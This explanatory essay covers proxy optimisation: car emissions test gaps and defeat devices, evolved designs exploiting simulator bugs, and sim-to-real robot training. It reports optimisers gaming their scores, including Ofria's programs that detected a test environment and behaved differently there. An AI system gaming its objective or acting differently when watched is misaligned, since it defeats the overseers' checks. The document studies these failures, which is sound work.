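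Over the same period, the average official emissions figure for new cars fell 30%, from 170 to 119 g/km. Tietge and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell only 10%, from 182 to 163 g/km. About two thirds of the official reduction therefore did not occur on the road. The cars did still improve, so the fleet as a whole shows inflation without over-optimisation. The regret is unknown because nobody knows which cars the makers would have built under a target based on road emissions.

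Drivers who log their fuel on a website are volunteers and may not be typical, but in Germany their results agree with those of a household panel designed to represent the population.

Driving style clearly affects the size of the gap. Users of the German website Spritmonitor.de can mark their style as economical, balanced or speedy. Economical driving lowered the gap by about 9 percentage points compared with balanced driving, and speedy driving raised it by about 7. But these differences stayed roughly constant over the years, while the gap grew for all three groups. By 2014 even the economical drivers' cars were emitting 29% more than the official figures.

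The Swiss motoring club TCS provides a better control. Every year it drives about 20 popular models for about 3,000 km each, and it says neither the driver nor the driving behaviour has changed. The gap it measured was about zero in 1996 and about 35% in 2017.

The percentage gap could also grow because the official figure falls, even if the difference in grams stays fixed. ICCT checked this in 2015 using Spritmonitor.de data. A constant difference of 15 g/km would have raised the gap from 8% in 2001 to 12% in 2014, but the observed gap reached 37%.

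Tuning explains the gap's growth much better than driving style does. The gap tended to jump when a carmaker redesigned a model, and it grew faster after 2007, around the time the CO2 limits arrived. It stopped growing after 2015, when carmakers had met one target and the next was still years away. Tietge and colleagues think this break between targets may be one reason for the plateau. They list other possible reasons: carmakers may have run out of ways to exploit the test or held back new models before the rules changed, and buyers were turning away from diesels, which have a larger gap than petrol cars.

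### Cars that detect the test

A car tuned to the test behaves the same way on the laboratory's rollers as on the road. Its maker has chosen equipment and test conditions that give good results on the rollers, mostly by using tolerances the rules allow. A defeat device, by contrast, detects a test and changes how the car behaves.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing a defeat device, software that detects an emissions test, in its diesel cars. The software used signals including the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers, and switched on the full emissions controls only during a test. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Tuning a car to the test and detecting the test both fall under the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, but different checks reveal them. If an inspector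 drives a tuned car through the same speed trace under the same conditions on a track, it should give roughly its laboratory result. Only a different trace or ordinary driving will reveal the tuning. A car with a defeat device can fail even on the original trace if the software doesn't detect the test.

Researchers from West Virginia University had found the excess emissions by driving diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments on board. The EU has since added on-road tests of nitrogen oxides to type approval, and most new cars have had to pass them since September 2019, according to Tietge and colleagues. A road test has no fixed speed pattern for software to detect or engineers to tune to, although it still has limits on conditions such as temperature and route.

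This guard does not cover fuel consumption. In 2017 ICCT asked for on-road CO2 tests with a limit on the gap, as already existed for pollutants, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). The best evidence that road checks would help comes from the United States, where independent on-road testing has long been standard. Uwe Tietge of ICCT told CleanTechnica that the gap had grown much less there than in Europe. American rules also differ from European ones in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the road checks.

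### A newer test and a fuel meter in every car

In September 2017 the EU began replacing the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), a laboratory test designed to represent real driving better. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) compared drivers' records for cars registered in 2018 with the official figures from both tests. The gap was 30% under the NEDC and about 8% under the WLTP.

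The gap then began to grow again. ICCT's *The gap between real-world and official values for CO2 emissions*, a press release from January 2024, put it at 14% for cars registered in 2022. Díaz and colleagues, who changed some of the calculation methods, give about 11% to 12% for 2021 to 2023 and find that the gap levelled off in 2024. By either estimate, carmakers took only a few years to reopen part of the gap that the new test had closed.

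The EU has also required a fuel meter in every new combustion car since 2021. The meter records the car's lifetime fuel use and distance, and garages read it during repairs and maintenance. These readings are closer to the true objective than any measure in the helmet studies. Díaz and colleagues analysed about 7.8 million cars and found the following gaps.

| | Registered 2021 | Registered 2022 | Registered 2023 |
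|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 17.8% | 18.2% | 19.4% |
| Diesel | 17.5% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Plug-in hybrid | 265% | 323% | 401% |
| Cars in the sample, all types | 3.9 million | 2.8 million | 1.2 million |

The petrol and diesel rows include hybrids that can't be plugged in. Their gaps are 5 to 7 points higher than the gaps from drivers' records, probably because the website attracts private owners, while companies register about 60% of new cars. Company drivers spend more time at motorway speeds and have less reason to save fuel.

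The results of even a reference evaluation this large depend on which cars it includes. The European Commission's first report on the meters gave a gap of 23.7% for petrol cars registered in 2021, well above the 17.8% in the table. It used 617,194 cars, or 7.2% of that year's registrations, according to CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier*. Early samples can contain too many expensive models, which are more likely to send their data to the manufacturer wirelessly. Díaz and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each model by its sales, which lowered the 2023 gap for cars other than plug-ins from 22.9% to 19.2%. Their 2023 figures may still change as more of those cars visit a garage.

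The average also hides large differences between brands. Leaving out plug-ins, Toyotas registered from 2021 to 2023 emitted 9% more than their official figures, while Renaults and Fiats emitted 26% more. If two cars had the same official figure of 120 g/km, the one with a 9% gap would emit 131 g/km on the road and the one with a 26% gap would emit 151 g/km. Official figures therefore not only understate emissions but can also lead a buyer who compares them to choose the wrong car. Some of the difference between brands may come from how their customers drive, and the meters can't separate that effect from the effect of tuning.

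So far the meters have not reduced the gap, which kept growing after they became compulsory, and carmakers still meet their targets using laboratory figures alone. That may change, because the Commission has until the end of 2026 to assess a mechanism that would adjust each manufacturer's CO2 performance from 2030 (ICCT, 2024). If a carmaker's gap grew from 18% to 23%, a correction for growth alone would raise its official average from 100 g/km to about 104, leaving the original 18% uncorrected.

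### The plug-in hybrid formula

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains, and an engine that does most of the work once the battery runs down. The laboratory tests the car in both states. Regulators then combine the two results using a utility factor, the share of the distance that they assume people drive on the battery:

official CO2 = u · B + (1 − u) · E,

where u is the utility factor, B is the emissions in battery mode and E is the emissions when the engine does the work.

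Take an invented car that emits 150 g/km on the engine and nothing on the battery. With an assumed electric share of 80%, its official figure is 0.2 × 150 = 30 g/km. If its owners really drive 30% of the distance on the battery, it emits 0.7 × 150 = 105 g/km, three and a half times as much. (Zero is generous, because the engine sometimes runs in battery mode as well.)

The formula also rewards the wrong improvements. If engineers make the engine 10% more efficient, the official figure falls by only 3 g/km, although the car emits 10.5 g/km less on the road. Fitting a larger battery lowers the official figure much more, because the utility factor rises with the car's electric range. Suppose a larger battery raises the assumed share of distance driven on electricity to 90% but makes the car heavier, so that it emits 155 g/km on the engine. The official figure drops to 15.5 g/km. If owners still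 drive only 30% of the distance on the battery, road emissions rise to 108.5 g/km, and the design is over-optimised for the test. However, owners who plug in would get further on each charge, which could offset the extra weight.

Driving behaviour matters far more for plug-in hybrids than for ordinary cars. Díaz and colleagues attribute the plug-in gap mainly to regulators overestimating the share of driving done on electricity. Carmakers didn't have to tune anything to benefit from that error, but it gave them a reason to sell plug-ins and to extend the cars' electric range.

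The newest figures come from data on cars registered in 2024, which the European Environment Agency (2026) published in September 2026. The campaign group Transport & Environment analysed 220,000 plug-in hybrids in the data. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*, from The Next Web, reports that these cars averaged 145 g/km on the road against an official 24, compared with 138 against 28 for cars registered a year earlier. A lower official figure alongside a higher road figure looks like over-optimisation, but the rise on the road is only 7 g/km and could partly reflect which cars were in the two early samples. The group's estimate for 2023 had itself been 135 g/km in an earlier analysis of 127,000 cars, *Plug-in hybrids pollute almost as much as petrol cars*.

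Plug-ins still emit less than ordinary petrol and diesel cars, which averaged 169 g/km in the 2024 data, but the official figures greatly exaggerate this advantage. A larger study by the Commission's research centre, *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025), gives similar results for 2021 to 2023, with 131 g/km for petrol plug-ins and 166 for ordinary petrol cars.

That exaggeration affects the rest of the fleet, since a car that emits 145 g/km counts as 24 towards its maker's target, which lets the maker sell models that emit more. Díaz and colleagues found that average official emissions from new cars with an engine, including plug-ins, fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while estimated road emissions fell by 1%. Nearly all the real reduction across the whole fleet came from battery-electric cars. In 2015 ICCT forecast a gap of 23% under the new test by 2020, and 31% by 2025. Cars other than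 plug-ins have stayed below that forecast, but with plug-ins included the average gap for 2021 to 2023 was 47%.

### Revising the assumed electric share

Lowering the utility factor corrects the assumption that causes the error. In the invented example, an assumed share of 40% would raise the official figure from 30 to 90 g/km, much closer to the 105 g/km emitted on the road. Engine efficiency would also count three times as much towards the official figure as before.

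The EU began to lower the factors in 2025 and planned stricter values for 29 November 2026. Ariadne (2025), an analysis from a German research project, judged the 2025 values still too optimistic and the 2026 values about right. Nobody has yet measured the effect on the gap, because the newest fuel-meter data cover cars registered in 2024.

Carmakers and their suppliers opposed the stricter step. In March 2026 they asked the President of the Commission for a freeze in a letter titled *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026). On 28 November, a day before the change was due, the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km, as Journal Auto's *Émissions de CO2* (2026) reported. Member states and the European Parliament could still object.

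The Commission says the delay will encourage carmakers to build plug-ins with longer electric ranges. Those cars receive the highest utility factors under the present formula, so the delay keeps the old assumption for the cars whose official figures it lowers most. The Commission has promised to update the factors regularly from 2030, using data from the road.

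## Creatures, circuits and robots evolved in simulators

Evolutionary searches breed designs by selection and random change. Unlike engineers who tune a car to a laboratory test after reading its rules, these searches have no information about the simulator except the scores it returns. They have still produced designs that exploit bugs the simulator's programmers did not know about.

The search begins with a population of random designs, each written as a string of numbers. The program then repeats four steps:

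1. It runs every design in the simulator and turns the result into a single score with a formula, the fitness function. This score is the proxy.
2. It picks parents, giving designs with higher scores a better chance.
3. It makes offspring by copying the parents with small random changes, often after splicing two parents together.
4. It replaces the old population with the offspring.

Designs that benefit from a tiny error in the simulator can take over the population if selection depends only on rank, not on the margin. Suppose the program ranks 50 designs and gives the top one twice as many offspring as the middle one. A variant that ranks first because of a tiny error in its favour will make up about half the population after five generations and more than 99% after eight, ignoring luck and further mutation. If a later mutation increases the benefit from the error, the new variant ranks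 first and spreads in the same way. Programmers check a simulator on the movements they expect to see, but random mutation produces many others.

### Exploits traced to their numerical cause

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of such results. One of the oldest concerns virtual creatures made of connected blocks, which Karl Sims evolved in the early 1990s. Some of those he bred for swimming reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small parts of their bodies.

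The cause was the simulator's way of computing motion. A computer can't follow a movement continuously, so it advances in short steps of length h. Sims's simulator used the simplest scheme, Euler's method, which assumes that speed and acceleration stay constant during each step. For a part that swings back and forth as if on a spring, with position x, speed v and angular frequency ω, the scheme gives

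x_new = x + h·v and v_new = v − h·ω²·x.

The energy of the swing, ½(v² + ω²x²) per unit of mass, should stay constant, but substituting the new values shows that each step multiplies it by 1 + h²ω². With a step of one thousandth of a second, a part that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy every second, which a programmer might never notice. The energy of a part that swings ten times a second grows about 50-fold every second. These figures are only illustrative, since a swimming creature also loses energy to the water, but they show why Euler's method worked well for ordinary motion and failed for fast twitching.

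Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with simulated soft robots built from cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer steps for robots with fewer cells, assuming that small bodies are more stable. The search reduced the robots to a few cells. During a long step, the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision and pushed them out. This added energy, making the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. In a step ten times as long, a cell moving at the same speed can sink ten times as deep. If the push grows with depth, as a spring's does, it can then add 100 times as much energy.

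In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving controllers for the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. His fitness function rewarded low forces on the aircraft, cable and pilot. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, which made him suspect the simulator. When a force was too large for the computer to store, the number rolled over to zero, as an old odometer does when it passes its highest reading. The program scored zero force as a gentle landing, so a controller that produced an enormous force could get a perfect score.

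Sims and Cheney fixed their simulators, and later searches produced realistic movement. Such fixes don't always work. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model didn't rule out. After they patched the model, the new results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Patching works when the search can reach only a few exploits, but nobody knows beforehand how many there are.

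In an experiment by Charles Ofria, small self-copying programs evolved something close to a defeat device. Ofria wanted to block any mutation that made the programs copy faster, so his system paused at each mutation, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the programs that survived were ones that stopped copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the normal environment. The programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test and copied faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population instead of in a separate test.

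Some failures in the collection came from the score rather than the simulator's physics. When Sims first tried to evolve walking, he scored creatures by their average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds, and he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A real tower would fall in the same way, so the physics was right, but the score counted falling as walking. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began. Peter Krcah, who wanted jumping, first measured how high a creature's centre of gravity rose, and some creatures were simply tall. He then measured the height reached by the block that started lowest, and got a creature shaped like a pole with a heavy head, which kicked up its foot and toppled head first. Its score was nearly ten times better than before, and Krcah only discovered why by watching it.

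### How common these exploits are

The collection can't show how often searches produce exploits, because nobody counted the searches that went well. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" selection. The accounts come from more than 50 researchers working on quite different problems, so exploits are clearly not limited to one simulator. The editors say that a mismatch between the intended goal and the score is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users, but they give no rate per search.

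The selection could mislead in either direction. People send in their strangest stories, which makes exploits look more frequent and more extreme than they are. But Lehman and colleagues note that researchers usually fix such bugs without publishing them. Mild exploits may also go unnoticed, because a swimmer that gains 10% from an integration error doesn't look suspicious the way one moving at ten times a plausible speed does.

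### A circuit evolved on a real chip

Since these exploits depend on errors in a simulator, one possible guard is to score every candidate on real hardware instead. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, did this with a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells and connections software can reconfigure. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells, and describing that corner's configuration took 1,800 bits.

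The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock or a few external components, but Thompson allowed neither. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 billionths of a second, whereas the two waves repeat every thousandth and ten-thousandth of a second. The search had to find an arrangement of very fast parts that could measure a slow signal, and many people thought that it couldn't be done.

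Thompson kept a population of 50 circuits. He played each one five bursts of each tone in random order, half a second per burst, while an instrument added up the output voltage. The score was

fitness = (1/10) · | k₁ · (sum of readings for 1 kHz) − k₂ · (sum of readings for 10 kHz) |.

With k₁ and k₂ both set to 1, the obvious choice, small effects of frequency on the measurement gave a positive score to useless circuits that passed the input straight to the output. The search got stuck on these circuits. Even though he was using real hardware, Thompson had to correct the score by adjusting the constants until such circuits scored zero.

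The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best one mostly copied its input, and by generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent playing tones.

To find out how the final circuit worked, Thompson fixed each cell's output in turn at a constant value and checked whether performance suffered. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, and some of those had no chain of connections to the circuit's output. Fixing one of these, near the top left corner, caused stray pulses or a slight delay. Fixing another, at the bottom right, badly degraded the circuit, although no other cell used its output. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring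 or by electromagnetic coupling. A simulator that treated the cells as logic gates would have left these effects out.

Unlike the twitching swimmers, this circuit did its job. Thompson saw the free use of physical effects as an advantage because it allowed a very small circuit. But the effects were specific to a particular piece of silicon at a particular temperature. During the search, the chip's case had stayed within about 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0 °C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone began to jump briefly to 5 volts. The circuit's only time reference was the natural speed of its components, which changes with temperature.

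Thompson then loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 area of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another circuit came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new area, so choosing the old winner meant a regret of about 7% there. After another 100 generations, the search had restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the original area, the same thing happened.

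The loss was modest and quick to repair, but it came from moving the circuit only a few cells across one chip. Chips from different batches might differ more, and Thompson's paper does not include a test on a second chip. A circuit for a product needs to work on every chip of that type, in any room. The score from one corner of one chip in one laboratory is a proxy for that, even though no simulator is involved. Thompson planned to score each circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. He thought this could make a general solution easier to evolve than a specialised one, but he didn't promise success.

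### Varying whatever the simulator gets wrong

Robots are harder to test than chips because they move in real time, run out of power and break. An early experiment that evolved obstacle avoidance on the Khepera, a small wheeled robot, took 65 hours to run 100 generations. Most researchers therefore evolve controllers in simulation and accept a reality gap, the loss of performance when the controller runs on the physical robot.

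Before the late 1990s, the usual advice was to build a careful simulator, validate it against the robot and add a realistic amount of noise. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, argued that a crude simulator would do as well if the designer kept the search from exploiting its faults. He divides a simulation into a base set, the few features that the task needs, and the features that the programmer must invent to make the simulation complete. The invented features should vary so widely between trials that no controller can depend on them. The base set should also vary, but only by about as much as the designer thinks the model is wrong. Each controller's fitness is an average over several trials, so a controller that relies on an unreliable feature will do well in some trials and badly in others, and will lose to one that doesn't rely on it.

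It matters that the variation happens *between* trials, because a search can exploit noise that is always present, like any other feature of the simulator. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and two colleagues had added extra noise at the same level in every trial. Controllers evolved to use the noise, and they failed on the real robot, where there was less of it.

Jakobi's first test used a T-shaped maze. The Khepera robot, 5.8 cm across, drives down a corridor and passes a light shining from the left or the right. At the junction it has to turn towards the side where the light was. The simulator consisted of about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers, and it contained no junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program moved it to the middle of a second one, facing the wall. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an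 opening, so Jakobi made the sensor readings from that wall meaningless. He also varied several features of the simulation between trials.

| Feature | Values used in simulation |
|---|---|
| Side of the light | Left or right |
| Width of the corridors | 13 to 23 cm |
| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm |
| Length of the lit stretch | 2 to 12 cm |
| Starting direction | Up to 22.5° off the line of the corridor |
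| Readings from the wall behind the robot at the junction | High, low or random |
| Error in wheel speed | Up to 1 cm per second either way |

A search equivalent to 17 months of continuous driving took about four hours. Jakobi ran one evolved controller on the real robot 60 times, and it succeeded every time. A third of the trials were in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation. A controller that failed once in 20 attempts on average would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 60 times in a row.

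In a second, harder test, a robot with a camera, hanging from a frame, had to move towards a white triangle and ignore a white square. Other researchers at the University of Sussex had already evolved controllers for this task directly on the robot, in about 36 hours. Those controllers succeeded about 80% of the time in favourable light and failed completely under flashing lamps. In Jakobi's simulator, camera pixels that pointed at a black wall returned anything from 0 to 13, and those that pointed at a white shape returned 14 or 15. Pixels that pointed at the floor or ceiling could return any value in the whole range. The way the values changed also differed from trial to trial, so a controller could rely only on the difference between black and white. On the real robot, under the flashing lamps, the controller evolved in the simulator succeeded in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the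 right and 97 of 100 with it on the left.

This is strong evidence that a controller from a very crude simulator can work in reality, but weaker evidence that the variation was responsible. Jakobi reports no run of either simulator with the variation switched off. In the second test he also changed the type of neural network, because the earlier type never evolved into a reliable controller under so much variation. His search covered the equivalent of three years of driving. The comparison with the earlier 80% therefore involves several changes at once.

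That difficulty with the earlier network also shows a drawback of the method. No controller succeeds if the simulator varies too much, but controllers can exploit its faults again if it varies too little. The designer also has to list the invented features, and Jakobi admits that some are subtle and hard to spot. Domain randomisation, common in robot learning, still applies much the same idea to a simulator's physical parameters. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, consider varied conditions necessary for crossing the reality gap, but say that researchers lack methods for choosing suitable ranges of variation.

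### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

Jakobi's method requires the designer to know in advance which parts of the simulator are unreliable. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes the transferability approach, which learns this from the robot instead. It uses a small number of real trials to measure the simulator's error for some controllers, then predicts the error for the others.

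In an invented example, a four-legged robot's bounding gait covers 2.0 metres in simulation but only 0.6 in reality, while its crawling gait covers 1.3 metres in simulation and 1.2 in reality. The simulator evidently models bounding poorly, perhaps because it handles hard landings badly. The program describes each gait with a few numbers, such as how long the feet stay off the ground, and fits a function from those numbers to a transferability score, which estimates how well simulation and reality will agree. It then searches for gaits that do well on both simulated distance and transferability. This search would reject the bounding gait without anyone having to find the simulator's error.

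The approach tries to predict inflation, and uses the transferability score to steer the search towards behaviour that the simulator models accurately. The search may therefore miss a gait that would work well in reality. If the best real gait is a bounding one, for example, but the simulator models bounding badly, the search may settle on a worse gait.

The transferability score is also a surrogate, fitted to very few points, so a gait unlike any the robot has tried may get a high score by mistake. Running the winner on the robot before accepting it would reveal this, and one more trial takes little extra work. The problem Thompson had with his chip is harder to detect. If all the real trials use one robot on one floor, the score will reflect where the simulator agrees with that robot on that floor.

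### An antenna that flew

Evolution in a simulator has also produced hardware that engineers trusted enough to launch. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) presented an evolved antenna and a prototype intended for flight. A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna for the mission by hand.

Hornby, Lohn and Linden used two evolutionary algorithms, one that evolved instructions for constructing the antenna and one that evolved a list of numbers describing it directly. They built and tested the best design from each, and both outperformed the contractor's hand-designed antenna. This comparison concerns regret rather than inflation, because an evolved antenna could fall well short of its simulated score and still beat the contractor's. But if a search had exploited a serious bug in the simulator, it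 would probably have produced an antenna worse than the contractor's.

The physics probably helped, because engineers can calculate the field around a rigid metal antenna from well-established equations. The errors that misled the searches for swimmers and soft robots came from simulating moving bodies and contact with the ground, which an antenna simulator doesn't need to model. An antenna simulator can still be wrong, for example about the effect of the spacecraft's body or of small manufacturing errors, so engineers still need to measure a finished prototype.

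That measurement is quick for an antenna. When a change in the spacecraft's orbit altered the requirements, the team adjusted little more than the fitness functions and ran the search again. According to NASA Tech Briefs, they had designed two new antennas and built and tested prototypes within a month, and one of the designs flew on the mission.

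## Robot controllers trained in simulation

Reinforcement learning produces a robot controller by trial and error. The controller, called a policy, is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. A physics simulator computes how the robot responds, and a formula awards points at each time step for behaviour such as keeping a pole upright. The total for one attempt is the return. After each batch of attempts, the learning algorithm adjusts the network to make commands that led to high returns more likely, and it continues until the returns stop rising. The simulated return is a proxy for the true objective, which is how well the policy controls the physical robot.

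The simulator needs a value for every mass, friction coefficient and motor delay. Engineers can enter their best estimates and train the policy in that one version. Or they can use domain randomisation, which draws the values at random from chosen ranges, so that the policy has to work in many versions of the simulator. But training can only sample a limited number of versions, and the policy's average score on those will tend to be higher than its average across the full ranges.

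### The bias from a limited sample of simulators

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect simulation optimisation bias. Let J(θ) be the average return of policy θ over the whole distribution of simulators, and Ĵₙ(θ) its average over a sample of n. Then

bias = E[ max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max over θ of J(θ).

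The first term is the expected value of the best score the search finds on its sample, and the second is the best score any policy can achieve over the whole distribution. This is the optimizer's curse again, with the luck coming from which simulators the search drew.

Jensen's inequality implies that the bias can't be negative. The search could always have picked θ*, the policy with the best average score over the whole distribution, so the highest score it finds must average at least J(θ*).

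The same reasoning shows why the bias shrinks as n grows. Leaving out each of n + 1 simulators in turn gives n + 1 groups of n. A policy's average over all the simulators equals the average of its group averages. Choosing the best policy for each group separately gives an average score at least as high as using one policy for every group. So the expected best score on n + 1 simulators is no higher than on n, while the second term of the formula stays the same.

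Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a catapult. Someone is sitting in it, either on Venus (with probability 0.7) or on Mars (0.3), and it is about to fire straight up. They can only choose how far to extend the spring, and they want to fly as low as possible. The height is

h = k(θ − x)² / (2mg),

where θ is the chosen extension, k the spring's stiffness, m the mass, g the planet's gravity and x the extension at which the spring exerts no force. On Mars x is 0.5 metres and on Venus it is 1.5. An extension of 0.5 metres would leave the passenger on the ground on Mars but launch them 169 metres up on Venus. The best compromise is about 1.25 metres, which gives an average height of 30.1 metres.

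The bias of 0.91 metres in the table is the paper's own figure, and the other values follow from its constants.

| Simulators sampled | Average height predicted from the sample | Actual average height | Simulation optimisation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 63.8 m | 30.1 m |
| 5 | 24.6 m | 35.9 m | 5.6 m |
| 30 | 29.2 m | 31.1 m | 0.91 m |
| Unlimited | 30.1 m | 30.1 m | 0 m |

With a single simulator, the search sets the spring for only one planet and predicts that the passenger won't leave the ground. With 30 simulators, the passenger flies about 1.8 metres higher than predicted. Half of this inflation is simulation optimisation bias, because the predicted height is 0.9 metres lower than even the best setting could achieve. The other half is regret, the extra height that results from choosing a setting that isn't quite the best. In general, the expected inflation is the simulation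 optimisation bias plus the expected regret.

### SPOTA, a test of when to stop training

Muratore and colleagues call a policy's regret over the distribution of simulators its optimality gap. Nobody can compute the gap exactly, since that would require the best policy for infinitely many simulators. Their algorithm, SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment), estimates it by comparing the policy with rivals trained on other simulators. Each round has six steps:

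1. Draw a few simulators, five in the first round, and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw new simulators and train a reference policy on them, starting from the candidate. Do this 20 times, with new simulators each time.
3. Run the candidate and each reference on that reference's simulators, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and record how much higher the reference's return is.
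4. Where the candidate beats the reference, look for another reference that does better on that simulator. If there is none, record a gap of zero.
5. Resample the list of gaps 1,000 times with replacement, a method called the bootstrap, and calculate an upper bound on the average gap with a confidence of about 95%.
6. If the bound is below a chosen threshold, stop and return the candidate. Otherwise, start again with more simulators.

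The bound in step 5 is twice the average gap minus the 5th percentile of the resampled averages. If the average gap is 42 points and the 5th percentile is 36, the bound is 48.

In step 3, the references have an advantage because they trained on the simulators used for the comparison and the candidate did not. If training always found the best policy, this would make the estimated gap too large on average, by exactly the simulation optimisation bias. In the catapult example, Muratore and colleagues added random errors to the candidate's setting to imitate an imperfect optimiser. The candidate's true gap was then about 4.2 metres, and the estimate from 30 simulators was about 5.0 metres. But reinforcement learning doesn't always find the best policy, and if the references are poor, the candidate's gap will look smaller than it is.

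The test also takes a lot of computation, because each round trains 21 policies and uses four fifths of its simulators for reference policies that will never run on a robot.

### Two balancing machines

Muratore and colleagues tried their policies on two laboratory machines. The ball-balancer tilts a plate with two motors to bring a ball to rest at its centre. The cart-pole drives a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright. A ball-balancer run in training lasts up to 2,000 time steps and earns at most one point per step. SPOTA stopped once the bound on the gap fell below 50 points, and the final bound was 46.

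For comparison, policies trained with a standard algorithm on a single nominal simulator, set to the manufacturer's values, solved the simulated tasks. On the physical ball-balancer they failed in all but 2 of 40 runs, and on the cart-pole they failed in all 10. The policies from SPOTA, and from an earlier method that also randomises the simulator, succeeded in most cases without further training. All the policies had trained with simulated sensor noise, so noise alone was not enough to protect the nominal ones.

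The nominal policies succeeded in simulation but failed on the machines, so their inflation was large. They also had regret, because the randomised policies did better on the same hardware. The experiment can't show over-optimisation, because that would require hardware tests of policies from different stages of training.

Another experiment suggests that training on one simulator can sometimes work. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (Xu and Tran, 2026) describes a cart-pole balancing policy trained on a single, carefully modelled simulator without randomisation. The policy worked on the physical cart-pole and recovered when someone tapped the pendulum up to about 14 degrees off vertical.

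### Errors that every simulator shares

SPOTA bounds how much performance a policy loses when masses, friction or delays vary, but only across simulators drawn from the distribution the designer chose. If all the simulators leave out the same physical effect, the candidate and reference policies are trained and compared without it, so the omission doesn't change the estimated gap. Sampling more simulators reduces the simulation optimisation bias but doesn't correct an error they all share.

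All the policies, including the randomised ones, lost more performance on the cart-pole than on the ball-balancer. Muratore and colleagues suspect the cause was the interaction between the rail and the cart's heavily worn plastic gear, which no version of the simulator modelled.

Policies can also exploit errors that all versions of a simulator share. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites earlier work in which navigation policies learned shortcuts through simulated space that a real robot couldn't cross. Varying the floor's friction would not reveal such a shortcut if every version of the simulator contains it. A more detailed simulator may not help either, since the same paper cites evidence that navigation policies can transfer better from a less detailed one.

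Some theoretical results are more optimistic, but they also assume that the simulators cover reality. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) defines the sim-to-real gap as the policy's regret in the real environment and assumes that one of the simulators matches that environment exactly. A policy with memory can then use the robot's early responses to identify the matching simulator and act accordingly. Under some further conditions, the regret over H steps grows roughly as √H, so the average regret per step approaches zero in long runs.

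One of these conditions is that the robot can get from any state to any other in a limited time. Without it, the regret can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. A robot that breaks a part during its first few steps can't return to its earlier state, so the guarantee would not cover it.

### Choosing the randomisation from real trials

Training can account for effects missing from the simulator if it uses some results from the robot. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020) do this in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*. Their algorithm, BayRn, searches for the distribution of simulators that produces the best policy on the real robot. It trains a policy on one distribution, runs it on the robot and records the return. After a few trials, it fits a surrogate model that predicts the real return from the distribution's settings, such as the average and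 variance of each mass, and uses this model to choose the next distribution to try. It stops when the real return passes a threshold.

BayRn doesn't try to make the simulator accurate. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) explains that, in systems with random disturbances, a simulator that predicts better doesn't necessarily produce better policies, and an imperfect one can produce the best policy under certain conditions. A method called SimOpt instead adjusts the distribution until simulated and recorded movements match. In tests by Muratore and colleagues, SimOpt sometimes produced extreme settings. Policies trained with those settings were useless, so the movements recorded from them were uninformative and the next adjustment was also poor.

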